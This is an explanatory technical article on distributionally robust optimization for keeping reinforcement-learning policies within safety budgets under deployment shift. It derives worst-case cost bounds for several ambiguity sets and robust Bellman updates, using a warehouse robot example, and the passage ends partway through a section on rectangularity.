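# Distributionally robust optimization against deployment shift in safe reinforcement learning

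## How a policy that met its safety limit in training can break it in use

Distributionally robust optimization is a way of making decisions when chance affects the outcome and nobody knows the exact probabilities. The decision-maker draws up a set of plausible probability distributions, judges each decision by its result under the distribution least favorable to it, and picks the one that does best. The method comes from statistics, operations research and control theory. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have adopted it because a policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data can keep accidents within a limit during training, then exceed that limit in use because conditions are different.

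### Rewards, costs and the safety budget

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting, observing the result and receiving a number that rates it. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) builds from a set of states, a set of actions, a transition kernel, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition kernel $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

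Nothing in this model separates a low reward from an accident. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which researchers usually credit to Altman's book of that name, adds a second number, the cost $c(s,a)$, and a safety budget $b$, the highest expected total cost that the policy may run up:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b.$$

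Both expectations depend on the policy and on the kernel. The designer controls only the policy.

Take a delivery robot in a warehouse. In the simplest version each trip counts as one decision, and the trip costs 1 if the robot touches something on the way and 0 if it does not. The expected cost of a trip is then simply the probability of a contact. In training this probability is 0.1 and the safety budget is 0.2, so the policy meets its limit with room to spare: about 100 contacts in a thousand trips, where the budget allows 200. (The budget limits an average. It does not promise that any single trip will pass without a contact.)

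Now the owner replaces the carpet with polished tiles. The wheels slip on tight turns, and the contact probability rises to, say, 0.25. The robot still takes the same action in every state, but its expected cost is now over the budget because the kernel has changed. In particular, a left turn beside a shelf is more likely to end against the shelf.

The robot's contact probability in training was 0.1 below its limit, and many trained policies would have a smaller margin. Moving faster usually makes contact more likely, so if a faster route earned more reward at a contact probability of exactly 0.2, the CMDP's optimal policy would take that route. Any change in deployment that made contact more likely would then push the policy over its limit.

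### Three sources of error

The nominal distribution is the one a designer estimates from training data or builds into a simulator. Deployment shift is any difference between the distribution a policy was trained on and the one it operates under in use. In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the difficulty of moving from simulation to real systems to existing techniques' simplifying assumption that the two environments are the same. The environments can differ for at least three reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

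One cause is estimating the kernel from too few samples. The usual method, as Chi and colleagues describe it, is to try each action in each state a number of times and record how often each next state follows. With few trials, these frequencies can be far from the true probabilities. Suppose the figure of 0.1 for the robot came from two contacts in twenty trips. A robot whose true contact probability was 0.25 would make two contacts or fewer in twenty trips about 9 per cent of the time, so the policy could have been over budget from the start. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, observed that practitioners at the time ignored such errors and computed the best policy as if the estimate were exact, although the best policy is quite sensitive to small changes in the probabilities.

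Optimization makes the problem worse. When a learner compares many policies on the same small dataset, the policy that looks best is often one whose estimate happened to be too favourable. Statisticians and management scientists call this the optimizer's curse. Under a safety budget, some fast policies appear to stay within the limit only by luck, and their speed makes them attractive to select. More data reduces this error. After two thousand trips, the standard error of the robot's contact rate would be below 0.01.

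More data does not correct an inaccurate simulator. Chi and colleagues analyse learning with a simulator that returns samples from the true kernel, so only the number of samples limits the estimate. Real simulators are approximations. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, point out that a simulation model is uncertain by definition, because its builders simplify the physics and do not measure every property of the real system. If the warehouse simulator has too much friction between wheel and floor, a million simulated trips will give a very precise estimate of the simulator's contact probability, but the real probability will be different. The difference between a simulator and the physical system is called the sim-to-real gap.

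Some simulator errors come from missing variables rather than wrong numbers. Wang and colleagues discuss real systems affected by variables that no sensor records and the simulator leaves out. Wheel wear could be one such variable. The contact probability would then depend on how far the robot had driven since its last service, and no single transition kernel over the recorded states would describe the robot's behaviour correctly.

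Finally, the world can change after training, so the nominal distribution may have been exactly right when training ended. The tiles are one example. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) mentions another, in which the road users around a self-driving car behave in ways the car did not meet in training. Neither a larger sample of the old world nor a better simulator of it would have helped. The designer has to judge beforehand what might change and by how much, and the old data contain little evidence about either.

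All three errors can be present in one deployment, and the robot's contact count does not distinguish them. Statistical theory gives bounds on sampling error that shrink as data accumulate, but it gives no such bounds for a wrong simulator or a later change unless someone has measured the real system or has reason to assume the change is limited.

### The robust problem

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place the method between two older ones. Stochastic programming assumes one known distribution $\mathbb{P}$ and minimizes the expected loss under it. Robust optimization drops probabilities altogether and minimizes the loss in the worst outcome that the decision-maker anticipates. Distributionally robust optimization keeps the expectation but takes the worst distribution:

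$$\min_{x}\; \max_{\mathbb{P}\in\mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}[\ell(x,Z)],$$

where $x$ is the decision, $Z$ the uncertain quantity, $\ell$ the loss and $\mathcal{P}$ the ambiguity set, the set of distributions over which the worst case is taken. (Many papers call it the uncertainty set.)

In the robot example, stochastic programming uses the contact probability of 0.1, and the policy passes. Robust optimization uses the worst outcome, a contact at cost 1, and so rejects every route on which contact is possible. In distributionally robust optimization, if the ambiguity set contains all contact probabilities from 0.05 to 0.18, the worst expected cost is 0.18. The policy then passes a stricter test than the original one without having to rule out contact.

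For a sequence of decisions the uncertain object is the transition kernel. A robust Markov decision process is a decision process whose kernel may be any member of an ambiguity set, usually a set centred on the nominal kernel, with a number called the radius that fixes how far the set reaches. (Definitions of the set differ mainly in how they measure the distance between two distributions.) With a safety budget, the problem is to find the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those whose worst-case cost stays within the budget:

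$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b.$$

*Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2021) describes the same aim in words, as the highest worst-case return from a policy that satisfies the constraints in all possible situations. Russel and colleagues write the problem as minimizing a performance cost instead of maximizing a reward, which changes only the signs.

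The formula contains two separate worst cases. A heavy load might be the worst condition for the robot's reward, since it slows every delivery, while a slippery floor is the worst condition for its cost. Only the worst case for cost affects safety. If the largest expected cost over the whole set is within the budget, so is the expected cost under each member, including the true one.

That argument holds only if the true kernel is in the ambiguity set. Nilim and El Ghaoui state this condition in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, where their policies tolerate arbitrary changes in the transition probabilities "within given sets". A robot whose designer guarded against contact probabilities up to 0.18 has no guarantee on tiles that raise the probability to 0.25. The guarantee also requires the algorithm to find the true worst case in the set or an upper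 bound on it, which is not assured when neural networks and sampled trips replace exact calculation. The guarantee covers only what the cost function records, so if the sensor does not register brushes against soft packaging, the guarantee does not limit them, whatever ambiguity set the designer chooses.

A further choice is whether the kernel may keep changing during use. Nilim and El Ghaoui treat the problem as a game against "nature", an imaginary opponent who picks the kernel either once or afresh at every step. The version with a fixed kernel seems hard to solve. The changing version can be solved with a variant of ordinary dynamic programming, and its worst case is at least as bad, so a cost limit that holds there also holds for a fixed kernel. If the real world is stable, the resulting policy is somewhat more cautious than it needs to be.

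A designer could make the set very large so that the membership condition is more likely to hold, but Wang and colleagues warn against both extremes. A weak adversary may leave out changes that the agent will face, while an overly strong one makes the agent prepare for unrealistic cases and act too cautiously. If the robot's set reaches up to 0.3, the present policy fails the test and the designer must find a slower one, which also delivers more slowly on the old carpet. If the set is larger still, there may be no policy that passes.

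### Domain randomization and adversarial training

Two other methods also expose a policy to varied or hostile conditions in training and are easy to confuse with optimizing for the worst case over a set of distributions.

Domain randomization trains a policy over many simulators whose physical parameters, such as friction or mass, the designer draws at random, usually to get good average performance. The robust problem considers the worst case instead. Suppose the simulator draws carpet and tiles equally often, and the contact probability is 0.05 on carpet and 0.25 on tiles. The average is 0.15, which is within the budget, so the policy passes. In a building with tiles throughout, the probability is 0.25 and the policy breaks the limit every working day. A worst-case test over the two floors would have used the 0.25 figure and failed the policy in training. Russel and colleagues say that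 domain randomization offers "no guarantees" for this kind of transfer. It may still work well in practice, which experiments can test.

Adversarial training uses a second agent that learns to disturb the policy within fixed limits, for example by pushing the robot or altering its sensor readings. Xu and colleagues note that many robust methods use such an opponent to represent natural uncertainty. Because the opponent looks for a bad case rather than an average one, the method is much closer to the robust problem, which Wang and colleagues present as a game between a controller and an adversary. But the limits usually apply to the size of each disturbance rather than the distance between distributions, so it can be hard to say which changed floors they correspond to. The opponent also has to learn, so a contact probability of 0.18 under attack measures the robot's performance only against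 the opponent it trained with. A better opponent might have raised it to 0.3.

### Origins

The idea is older than reinforcement learning. Kuhn and colleagues report that it is usually credited to Herbert Scarf, who in his 1958 paper, *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, studied how much stock a seller should order before knowing the demand. Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order that does best under the least favourable distribution with that mean and variance.

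Work on decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities goes back at least to 1973. According to Iyengar (2005), the early papers confined the probabilities to a given set without explaining how to construct it, and their methods took far more computation than the ordinary problem. In 2005, two largely independent papers, Iyengar's and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, built these sets from statistical confidence regions and showed that the robust calculation takes only a little more computation than the ordinary one. In Nilim and El Ghaoui's path-planning example, the robust method gave a much better worst-case expected travel time even with only a crude guess at the level of uncertainty.

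In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2010) took the worst case over probability distributions on the unknown parameters, rather than over the parameters themselves. They started from a series of nested sets, each with its own probability of containing the true parameters, and sought the best policy under the worst distribution consistent with this information. They proved that the problem reduces to a standard robust decision process with a single set. Some writers, including Xu and colleagues, reserve the term "distributionally robust" for this formulation. Wang and colleagues apply it to a worst case over kernels, which is reasonable because a kernel is itself a collection of probability distributions over next states.

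None of this work had a safety budget. Russel and colleagues added one in 2020, mainly to help transfer policies from simulators to real systems. Their experiment, again on an inventory problem, did not test a wrong simulator or a later change, because it used 100 samples of each state and action from the true distribution and set the radius by a formula for sampling error. They reported the distribution of returns, which was slightly lower on average for the robust policies than for the ordinary one, but not how often any policy exceeded its budget.

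## Mathematics for one decision: the worst expected cost in an ambiguity set

To check a policy against a robust safety limit, the designer needs the largest expected cost that any distribution in the ambiguity set produces. For one trip of the warehouse robot under a fixed policy, let $Z$ be the outcome, $\ell(Z)$ its cost and $\hat{\mathbb{P}}$ the nominal distribution. The quantity to compute is

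$$\sup_{\mathbb{P}\in\mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}[\ell(Z)],$$

where "sup" is in effect the maximum. Kuhn and colleagues call this nature's subproblem, after the imaginary opponent who picks the distribution.

When the robot's contact cost is 0 or 1, the worst expected cost is the largest contact probability in the set. Most outcomes have more detail. If $Z$ records by how many centimetres the robot cleared the shelf, the set usually contains infinitely many distributions, and no program can try them all. Duality, a standard optimization technique, replaces that search with a search over a few numbers. The robot's simple cost is still useful because the reader can check every formula on it by hand.

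### Prices in place of distributions

An f-divergence compares two distributions by the ratio of the probabilities they give to each outcome. It needs a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, so that equal probabilities contribute nothing:

$$D_f(\mathbb{P},\hat{\mathbb{P}})=\sum_z \hat p(z)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(z)}{\hat p(z)}\right).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence uses $f(s)=s\log s-s+1$, the chi-squared divergence $(s-1)^2$, and the total variation distance $\tfrac12|s-1|$. The ambiguity set is the ball of radius $r$ containing all distributions $\mathbb{P}$ with $D_f(\mathbb{P},\hat{\mathbb{P}})\le r$.

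Let $w(z)=p(z)/\hat p(z)$ be the weight by which the opponent multiplies the nominal probability of outcome $z$. The expected cost under $\mathbb{P}$ is then the nominal average of $w\ell$. The opponent has two rules to obey: the new probabilities must sum to one, so the average weight is 1, and the average of $f(w)$ must not exceed $r$. Now let the opponent break the rules but pay for it, at a price $\eta$ per unit of extra probability and a price $\lambda\ge 0$ per unit of extra divergence. The opponent's objective becomes

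$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}[w\ell]+\eta\,\big(1-\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}[w]\big)+\lambda\,\big(r-\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}[f(w)]\big).$$

For weights that obey both rules, the middle term is zero and the last term is not negative. The maximum of this expression over all weights is therefore at least the worst expected cost. It is also much easier to find, since the opponent can now choose the weight of each outcome separately. Doing so, and then picking the prices that give the lowest bound, leads to the dual formula:

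$$\sup_{\mathbb{P}\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}[\ell(Z)]\;\le\;\inf_{\eta,\;\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{\eta+\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}\Big[\lambda f^*\!\Big(\frac{\ell(Z)-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\},\qquad f^*(t)=\sup_{s\ge0}\{ts-f(s)\}.$$

Only two unknown numbers remain, and the expectation is under the nominal distribution, from which the designer can draw samples. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal under mild conditions, chiefly that the radius is positive and $f$ is continuous at 1. (This form assumes that the opponent can only reweight outcomes that already have positive nominal probability.)

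The inequality is useful for safety even without the equality. Any pair of prices gives a valid upper bound, so a program that stops before finding the best pair overstates the worst expected cost and makes the policy more cautious. This holds only if the program computes the nominal expectation accurately, because an estimate from a few trips can fall below the true value.

### Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared balls

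For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $f^*(t)=e^t-1$. The best $\eta$ for each $\lambda$ then has an explicit formula, and one unknown remains:

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\log \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}\big[e^{\ell(Z)/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

In the worst distribution, the probability of each outcome is its nominal probability times a factor proportional to $e^{\ell(z)/\lambda}$. High-cost outcomes are therefore more likely than under the nominal distribution, and a smaller $\lambda$ strengthens this effect.

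The robot's nominal contact probability is 0.1. The ball that just reaches 0.2 has radius

$$0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.1}+0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.9}=0.1386-0.0942\approx0.044.$$

The dual formula should recover 0.2 from this radius. It gives 0.203 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.215 at $\lambda=2$, which are valid upper bounds but too high. The minimum is at $\lambda\approx1.233$, where $1.233\times(0.0444+\log 1.125)=0.2$.

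A search over one number can still be hard in a large learning problem. Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023) study one-step decisions from recorded data in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*. They note that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method for large datasets, generally fails to converge on the Kullback-Leibler problem because the variance of the sampled objective and its gradients explodes as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

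With the chi-squared divergence, the dual again reduces to one unknown:

$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+r}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}\big[(\ell(Z)-\eta)_+^2\big]}\Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Here $\eta$ acts as a threshold. Only costs above it count, and they count by the square of the excess. Outcomes below the threshold have probability zero in the worst distribution.

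If the ball is small enough that no outcome loses all its probability, the formula becomes simpler still:

$$\sup_{\mathbb{P}\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}[\ell(Z)]=\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}[\ell(Z)]+\sqrt{r\,\mathbb{V}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}[\ell(Z)]}.$$

Here $\mathbb{V}$ is the variance. Kuhn and colleagues derive that, for any bounded function of the outcome, the squared difference between its means under the two distributions, divided by its nominal variance, is at most the chi-squared divergence. Applying this to the cost and rearranging gives the right-hand side as an upper bound. The opponent reaches this bound with the weights $1+\sqrt{r/\mathbb{V}}\,(\ell-\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}[\ell])$ if none of them is negative.

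For the robot, raising the contact probability from 0.1 to 0.2 puts a weight of 2 on contact and 8/9 on no contact. The radius is $0.1\times(2-1)^2+0.9\times(8/9-1)^2\approx0.111$. The nominal variance is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$, so the formula gives a worst expected cost of $0.1+\sqrt{0.111\times0.09}\approx0.2$.

A small chi-squared ball therefore has the same effect as a penalty on the standard deviation of the cost. If two policies have the same average cost, the one whose cost varies more has the higher worst-case expected cost. Machine learning practitioners use such penalties, called regularization, to keep a model from fitting the noise in its training data too closely.

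Both balls suit shifts in how often familiar outcomes occur. For example, if the warehouse sends more orders through a narrow aisle, the same kinds of contact may become more common. Neither ball contains a distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability under the nominal distribution.

### Total variation and conditional value at risk

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. In a ball of radius $r$, the opponent may move a total probability of $r$ to any outcome at all. The worst choice is to take it from the cheapest outcomes and put it on the most expensive one, so the worst expected cost is

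$$r\,\max_z \ell(z)+\inf_{\eta}\Big\{(1-r)\,\eta+\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}\big[(\ell(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

The second term is the nominal cost that remains after the opponent removes the fraction $r$ of outcomes with the lowest cost. For the robot and a radius of 0.1, the opponent moves 10 percentage points of probability from "no contact" to "contact". The moved trips contribute $0.1\times1$ and the original contacts contribute another 0.1, so the worst expected cost is 0.2.

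Kuhn and colleagues connect this set to Huber's contamination model in statistics, in which a fraction $r$ of the data comes from an arbitrary source. That is a reasonable picture if one trip in ten might take place under conditions nobody has described. It is also a pessimistic one, because the maximum cost enters the formula however unlikely it was in training. (Some versions of the set limit the maximum to outcomes with positive nominal probability.)

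Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks at first like a different idea. It is the average cost over a stated worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes, and it involves only the nominal distribution. It is nevertheless a worst case over a set of distributions, namely those that multiply no outcome's probability by more than $1/\beta$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta[\ell(Z)]=\sup\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}[w\ell]\;:\;0\le w\le \tfrac1\beta,\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}[w]=1\Big\}=\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}\big[(\ell(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

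To see why, imagine the opponent choosing the weights. Every unit of probability does the most damage on the most expensive outcomes, so the opponent gives these the full weight $1/\beta$ and works downwards until the new probabilities add up to one. At that point the weighted outcomes have a nominal probability of exactly $\beta$ and the others have weight zero. What remains is the plain average over the worst fraction $\beta$. (If an outcome lies across the boundary, the opponent uses only part of it.)

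The worst half of the robot's trips includes all the contacts, which have probability 0.1, so the CVaR is $0.1/0.5=0.2$. Equivalently, the opponent reweights the trips to double the contact probability, which is the most that $\beta=0.5$ allows.

The dual formula follows from the general one if $f(s)$ is 0 for $s$ between 0 and $1/\beta$ and infinite elsewhere. Then $f^*(t)=(t)_+/\beta$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ drops out. Like CVaR, every risk measure that satisfies a short list of axioms and a continuity condition equals a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions, a result Kuhn and colleagues credit to Artzner and colleagues (1999) and Delbaen (2002). A designer who limits CVaR over the worst half of trips therefore also protects the policy against every shift that at most doubles the probability of each outcome.

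### Wasserstein balls

None of these sets takes account of how similar two outcomes are. A trip that clears the shelf by 1 centimetre and one that clears it by a metre both have cost 0, and an f-divergence treats them alike. The Wasserstein distance starts from a distance $d(z,\hat z)$ between outcomes and measures how far probability has to move:

$$W(\mathbb{P},\hat{\mathbb{P}})=\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[d(Z,\hat Z)\big].$$

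Here $\gamma$ is a transport plan, which states how much probability goes from each nominal outcome $\hat z$ to each new outcome $z$. The usual comparison is with reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on both the amount of sand and the distance. The dual formula has one unknown:

$$\sup_{W(\mathbb{P},\hat{\mathbb{P}})\le r}\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}[\ell(Z)]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}\Big[\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(z)-\lambda\, d(z,\hat Z)\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

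$\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of distance. For each nominal outcome, the opponent searches for a nearby outcome whose extra cost exceeds the penalty for moving there. Kuhn and colleagues show that equality holds if the radius is positive, the nominal expected cost is not minus infinity, and the cost function's value at every point is at least as high as the values it approaches nearby. The contact cost, as a function of clearance, meets the last condition because it is already 1 at a clearance of 0. The inner search makes the method slower than the Kullback-Leibler method, and Shen and colleagues propose a smoothed version to reduce the computation.

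Suppose the distance between two outcomes is the difference in their costs. To raise the robot's contact probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the opponent moves a probability of 0.1 over a distance of 1, so the radius is 0.1. The dual formula is minimized at $\lambda=1$, where no move raises the cost by more than its penalty, and the result is $1\times0.1+0.1=0.2$. The radius equals the total variation radius because the cost has only two values, one unit apart. In general, total variation is the transport distance in which any two different outcomes are one unit apart.

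Measuring distance in centimetres of clearance gives a different number. Suppose 10 per cent of nominal trips end in contact (clearance 0), 20 per cent clear the shelf by 5 centimetres and 70 per cent by 30 centimetres. Moving the 5-centimetre trips to 0 adds the most contacts for a given Wasserstein distance. Moving half of them uses $0.1\times5=0.5$ centimetres, so a radius of 0.5 centimetres also gives a worst case of 0.2. If those trips had cleared the shelf by 10 centimetres, the same radius would have given only 0.15. Of two policies with the same contact rate in training, the one that leaves more room can therefore have the lower worst case over a Wasserstein ball.

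The set suits shifts that change outcomes by limited amounts, such as wheels that slip slightly further on tiles. Its usefulness depends heavily on the chosen distance. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe this choice as a way to build in knowledge of the task, for example by using travel distance for navigation or kinematic distance for a robot arm. They also list a badly specified distance among the reasons such methods fail.

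There is a simple upper bound when the cost changes gradually. If it never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, then $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the cost, and

$$\sup_{W(\mathbb{P},\hat{\mathbb{P}})\le r}\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}[\ell(Z)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}[\ell(Z)]+rL.$$

Moving probability over an average distance of $r$ cannot raise the average cost by more than $rL$, where $L$ is the steepest slope of the cost. This extra term is another form of regularization, which penalizes how sharply the cost reacts to the outcome. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the bound is exact for logistic regression and many other linear prediction models. It does not help with the 0-or-1 contact cost as a function of clearance, because that cost jumps at zero and has no finite slope there. If distance is measured as the difference in cost, $L=1$ for every policy, and the bound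 amounts to lowering the safety budget by $r$.

### Moment sets

A designer may know, or be willing to assume, only a few averages of the outcome, such as its mean and variance. A moment set contains every distribution for which these averages lie within given limits, so the designer does not have to specify a complete nominal distribution.

Suppose we know only that the robot's clearance $z$ has a mean of 20 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10. The function $(z-25)^2/625$ equals 1 at a clearance of 0 and is never negative, so it is at least as large as the contact cost everywhere. Its expectation depends only on the mean and variance of $z$, and equals $(100+5^2)/625=0.2$. So no distribution with this mean and variance has a contact probability above 0.2. A distribution with a clearance of 0 on 20 per cent of trips and 25 centimetres on the rest reaches this bound.

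The dual problem for moment sets generalizes this trick. Among all quadratic functions that lie on or above the cost, it finds the one with the lowest expectation. In practice the designer has only estimates of the moments, and Delage and Ye (2010) proposed a set that allows for errors in them. As Kuhn and colleagues present it, the set concerns a vector of measurements $Z$ with estimated mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$. Let $Y=Z-\hat\mu$ be the deviation from the estimated mean and $m$ the expected value of $Y$ under $\mathbb{P}$. The set then contains all distributions with

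$$m^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}m\le\gamma_1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}\big[YY^\top\big]\preceq\gamma_2\hat\Sigma.$$

The number $\gamma_1$ limits how far the true mean may lie from the estimate. The matrix inequality limits the spread around $\hat\mu$ in every direction to $\gamma_2$ times the estimated variance. Duality reduces the worst expected cost to

$$\inf_{a,\;b,\;C\succeq0}\;a+\sqrt{\gamma_1\,b^\top\hat\Sigma\, b}+\gamma_2\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma C)\quad\text{subject to}\quad a+b^\top(z-\hat\mu)+(z-\hat\mu)^\top C(z-\hat\mu)\ge\ell(z)\;\text{ for all } z.$$

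The unknowns are the coefficients of the quadratic function, three for a single measurement and more for a vector. The condition must hold at every $z$, but for a cost made of linear pieces it becomes a finite set of matrix inequalities that standard software can solve. In the clearance example, $\gamma_1=0.01$ and $\gamma_2=1.1$ allow the mean to fall to 19 centimetres and the variance to rise to 109. This raises the worst contact probability from 0.2 to 0.232, which is over the robot's budget.

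Using a moment set assumes that a shift approximately preserves the chosen averages but may change anything else, so these sets are often too wide. For example, if the clearance followed a normal distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 10, the probability of contact would be about 0.023, roughly a ninth of the worst case. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so moment sets always include implausible distributions that plentiful data would rule out. Adding conditions on higher moments narrows the set but generally makes the problem computationally intractable.

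### Why a radius means nothing without its distance

For the robot's contact cost, five different settings give the same worst case of 0.2. The table lists them, along with the smallest settings that would cover the polished tiles, where the contact probability is 0.25. The last column applies the settings for 0.2 to a second policy, which almost never touches anything. On one trip in a hundred, however, it knocks over a shelf at a cost of 10, so its nominal expected cost is also 0.1.

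| Ambiguity set | Size for a worst case of 0.2 | Size that just covers the tiles (0.25) | Worst case for the shelf-toppling policy, at the size for 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| Chi-squared | 0.111 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.52 |
| Wasserstein, on the cost | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| CVaR | worst 50% of trips | worst 40% of trips | 0.2 |

The worst expected costs in the five settings agree for the first policy but differ by a factor of more than five for the second. Under total variation, the opponent can move 10 percentage points of probability onto a toppled shelf, which adds 1 to the expected cost. In the Wasserstein ball, moving probability to a toppled shelf is ten times as far as moving it to an ordinary contact, so the opponent can move only 1 percentage point there. CVaR again lets the opponent at most double the probability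 of a toppled shelf, from 1 per cent to 2. With a budget of 0.2, the second policy passes under Wasserstein and CVaR and fails under the other three.

The scale of the radius also depends on conventions that the divergence's name doesn't specify. The radius of 0.044 assumes natural logarithms, and in base 2 it would be 0.064. The Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared divergences also change when the two distributions swap places. With the nominal distribution as the first argument, the radius that reaches 0.2 is about 0.037 instead of 0.044 for Kullback-Leibler, and about 0.063 instead of 0.111 for chi-squared. The order of the Wasserstein distance matters too. A common variant averages the squared distance and then takes the square root, and if 0 and 1 are the only possible costs, its radius for the robot is 0.316.

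A distribution's distance from the nominal one also does not measure how dangerous it is. Shen and colleagues constructed two shifts in a patient population's risk index, both at a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.21 from the original. Their Wasserstein distances from the original, computed with squared differences, were 2.07 and 1.42. The shift at 2.07 was easier for a treatment policy because it had fewer high-risk patients. A Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.21 includes both shifted populations, but a Wasserstein ball of radius 1.5 includes only the one with more high-risk patients.

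## Mathematics for sequences of decisions: robust policies with safety limits

The calculations so far treated a trip as one decision, but a trip consists of many, and a mistake can have lasting effects. For example, a robot that hits a shelf may stay wedged against it for several steps. The designer therefore needs to find the largest expected total cost over a whole run, where the opponent chooses an entire transition kernel. Under the right assumption, the search for this kernel splits into many one-decision problems.

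### The robust Bellman operator

Dynamic programming computes a long-run cost by repeating a one-step calculation. Let $V(s)$ be the current estimate of the expected total discounted cost from state $s$. For a policy $\pi$, the robust Bellman operator turns $V$ into a better estimate:

$$(\mathcal{T}^{\pi}V)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

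Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of next-state distributions that the opponent may use after action $a$ in state $s$. The ordinary Bellman operator uses the nominal distribution instead of taking a maximum over this set. For rewards, the maximum becomes a minimum.

Suppose the robot is either free or wedged. Each step has a cost of 0 while the robot is free and 1 while it is wedged, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under a fixed policy, a free robot gets wedged with nominal probability 0.1, and a wedged robot stays wedged with nominal probability 0.5. With a total variation ball of radius 0.1 at each state, the opponent can raise these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.6.

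Start with $V=0$ in both states. The first update adds only the immediate costs, so $V(\text{free})=0$ and $V(\text{wedged})=1$. The second update gives

$$V(\text{free})=0+0.9\,(0.8\times0+0.2\times1)=0.18,\qquad V(\text{wedged})=1+0.9\,(0.4\times0+0.6\times1)=1.54.$$

The nominal kernel would have given 0.09 and 1.45. Further updates raise the worst-case estimates until they settle at about 2.81 and 4.38, compared with 1.41 and 2.97 under the nominal kernel. An error of 0.1 in each of two probabilities roughly doubles the expected cost of a run that starts free. That cost is within a safety budget of 2 under the nominal kernel but exceeds it in the worst case.

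The updates converge because each one reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, a property called contraction. In the example, 58 updates are enough to bring the error below 0.01. The maximum inside the operator is the one-decision problem with $V(s')$ as the cost of outcome $s'$, so the dual formulas for the balls apply at every state and action. To find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, the designer replaces the average over the policy's actions with the minimum over all actions.

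### Rectangularity

The operator lets the opponent pick the worst distribution separately in each state. This is correct only if every combination of such picks is itself a kernel in the ambiguity set. That assumption is rectangularity. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, distinguish three versions:

- Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the opponent chooses independently for every state and action.
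- Under s-rectangularity, the choices are independent across states, but the choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.
- Under r-rectangularity, each next-state distribution is a mixture of a few component distributions, and the opponent varies the components independently.

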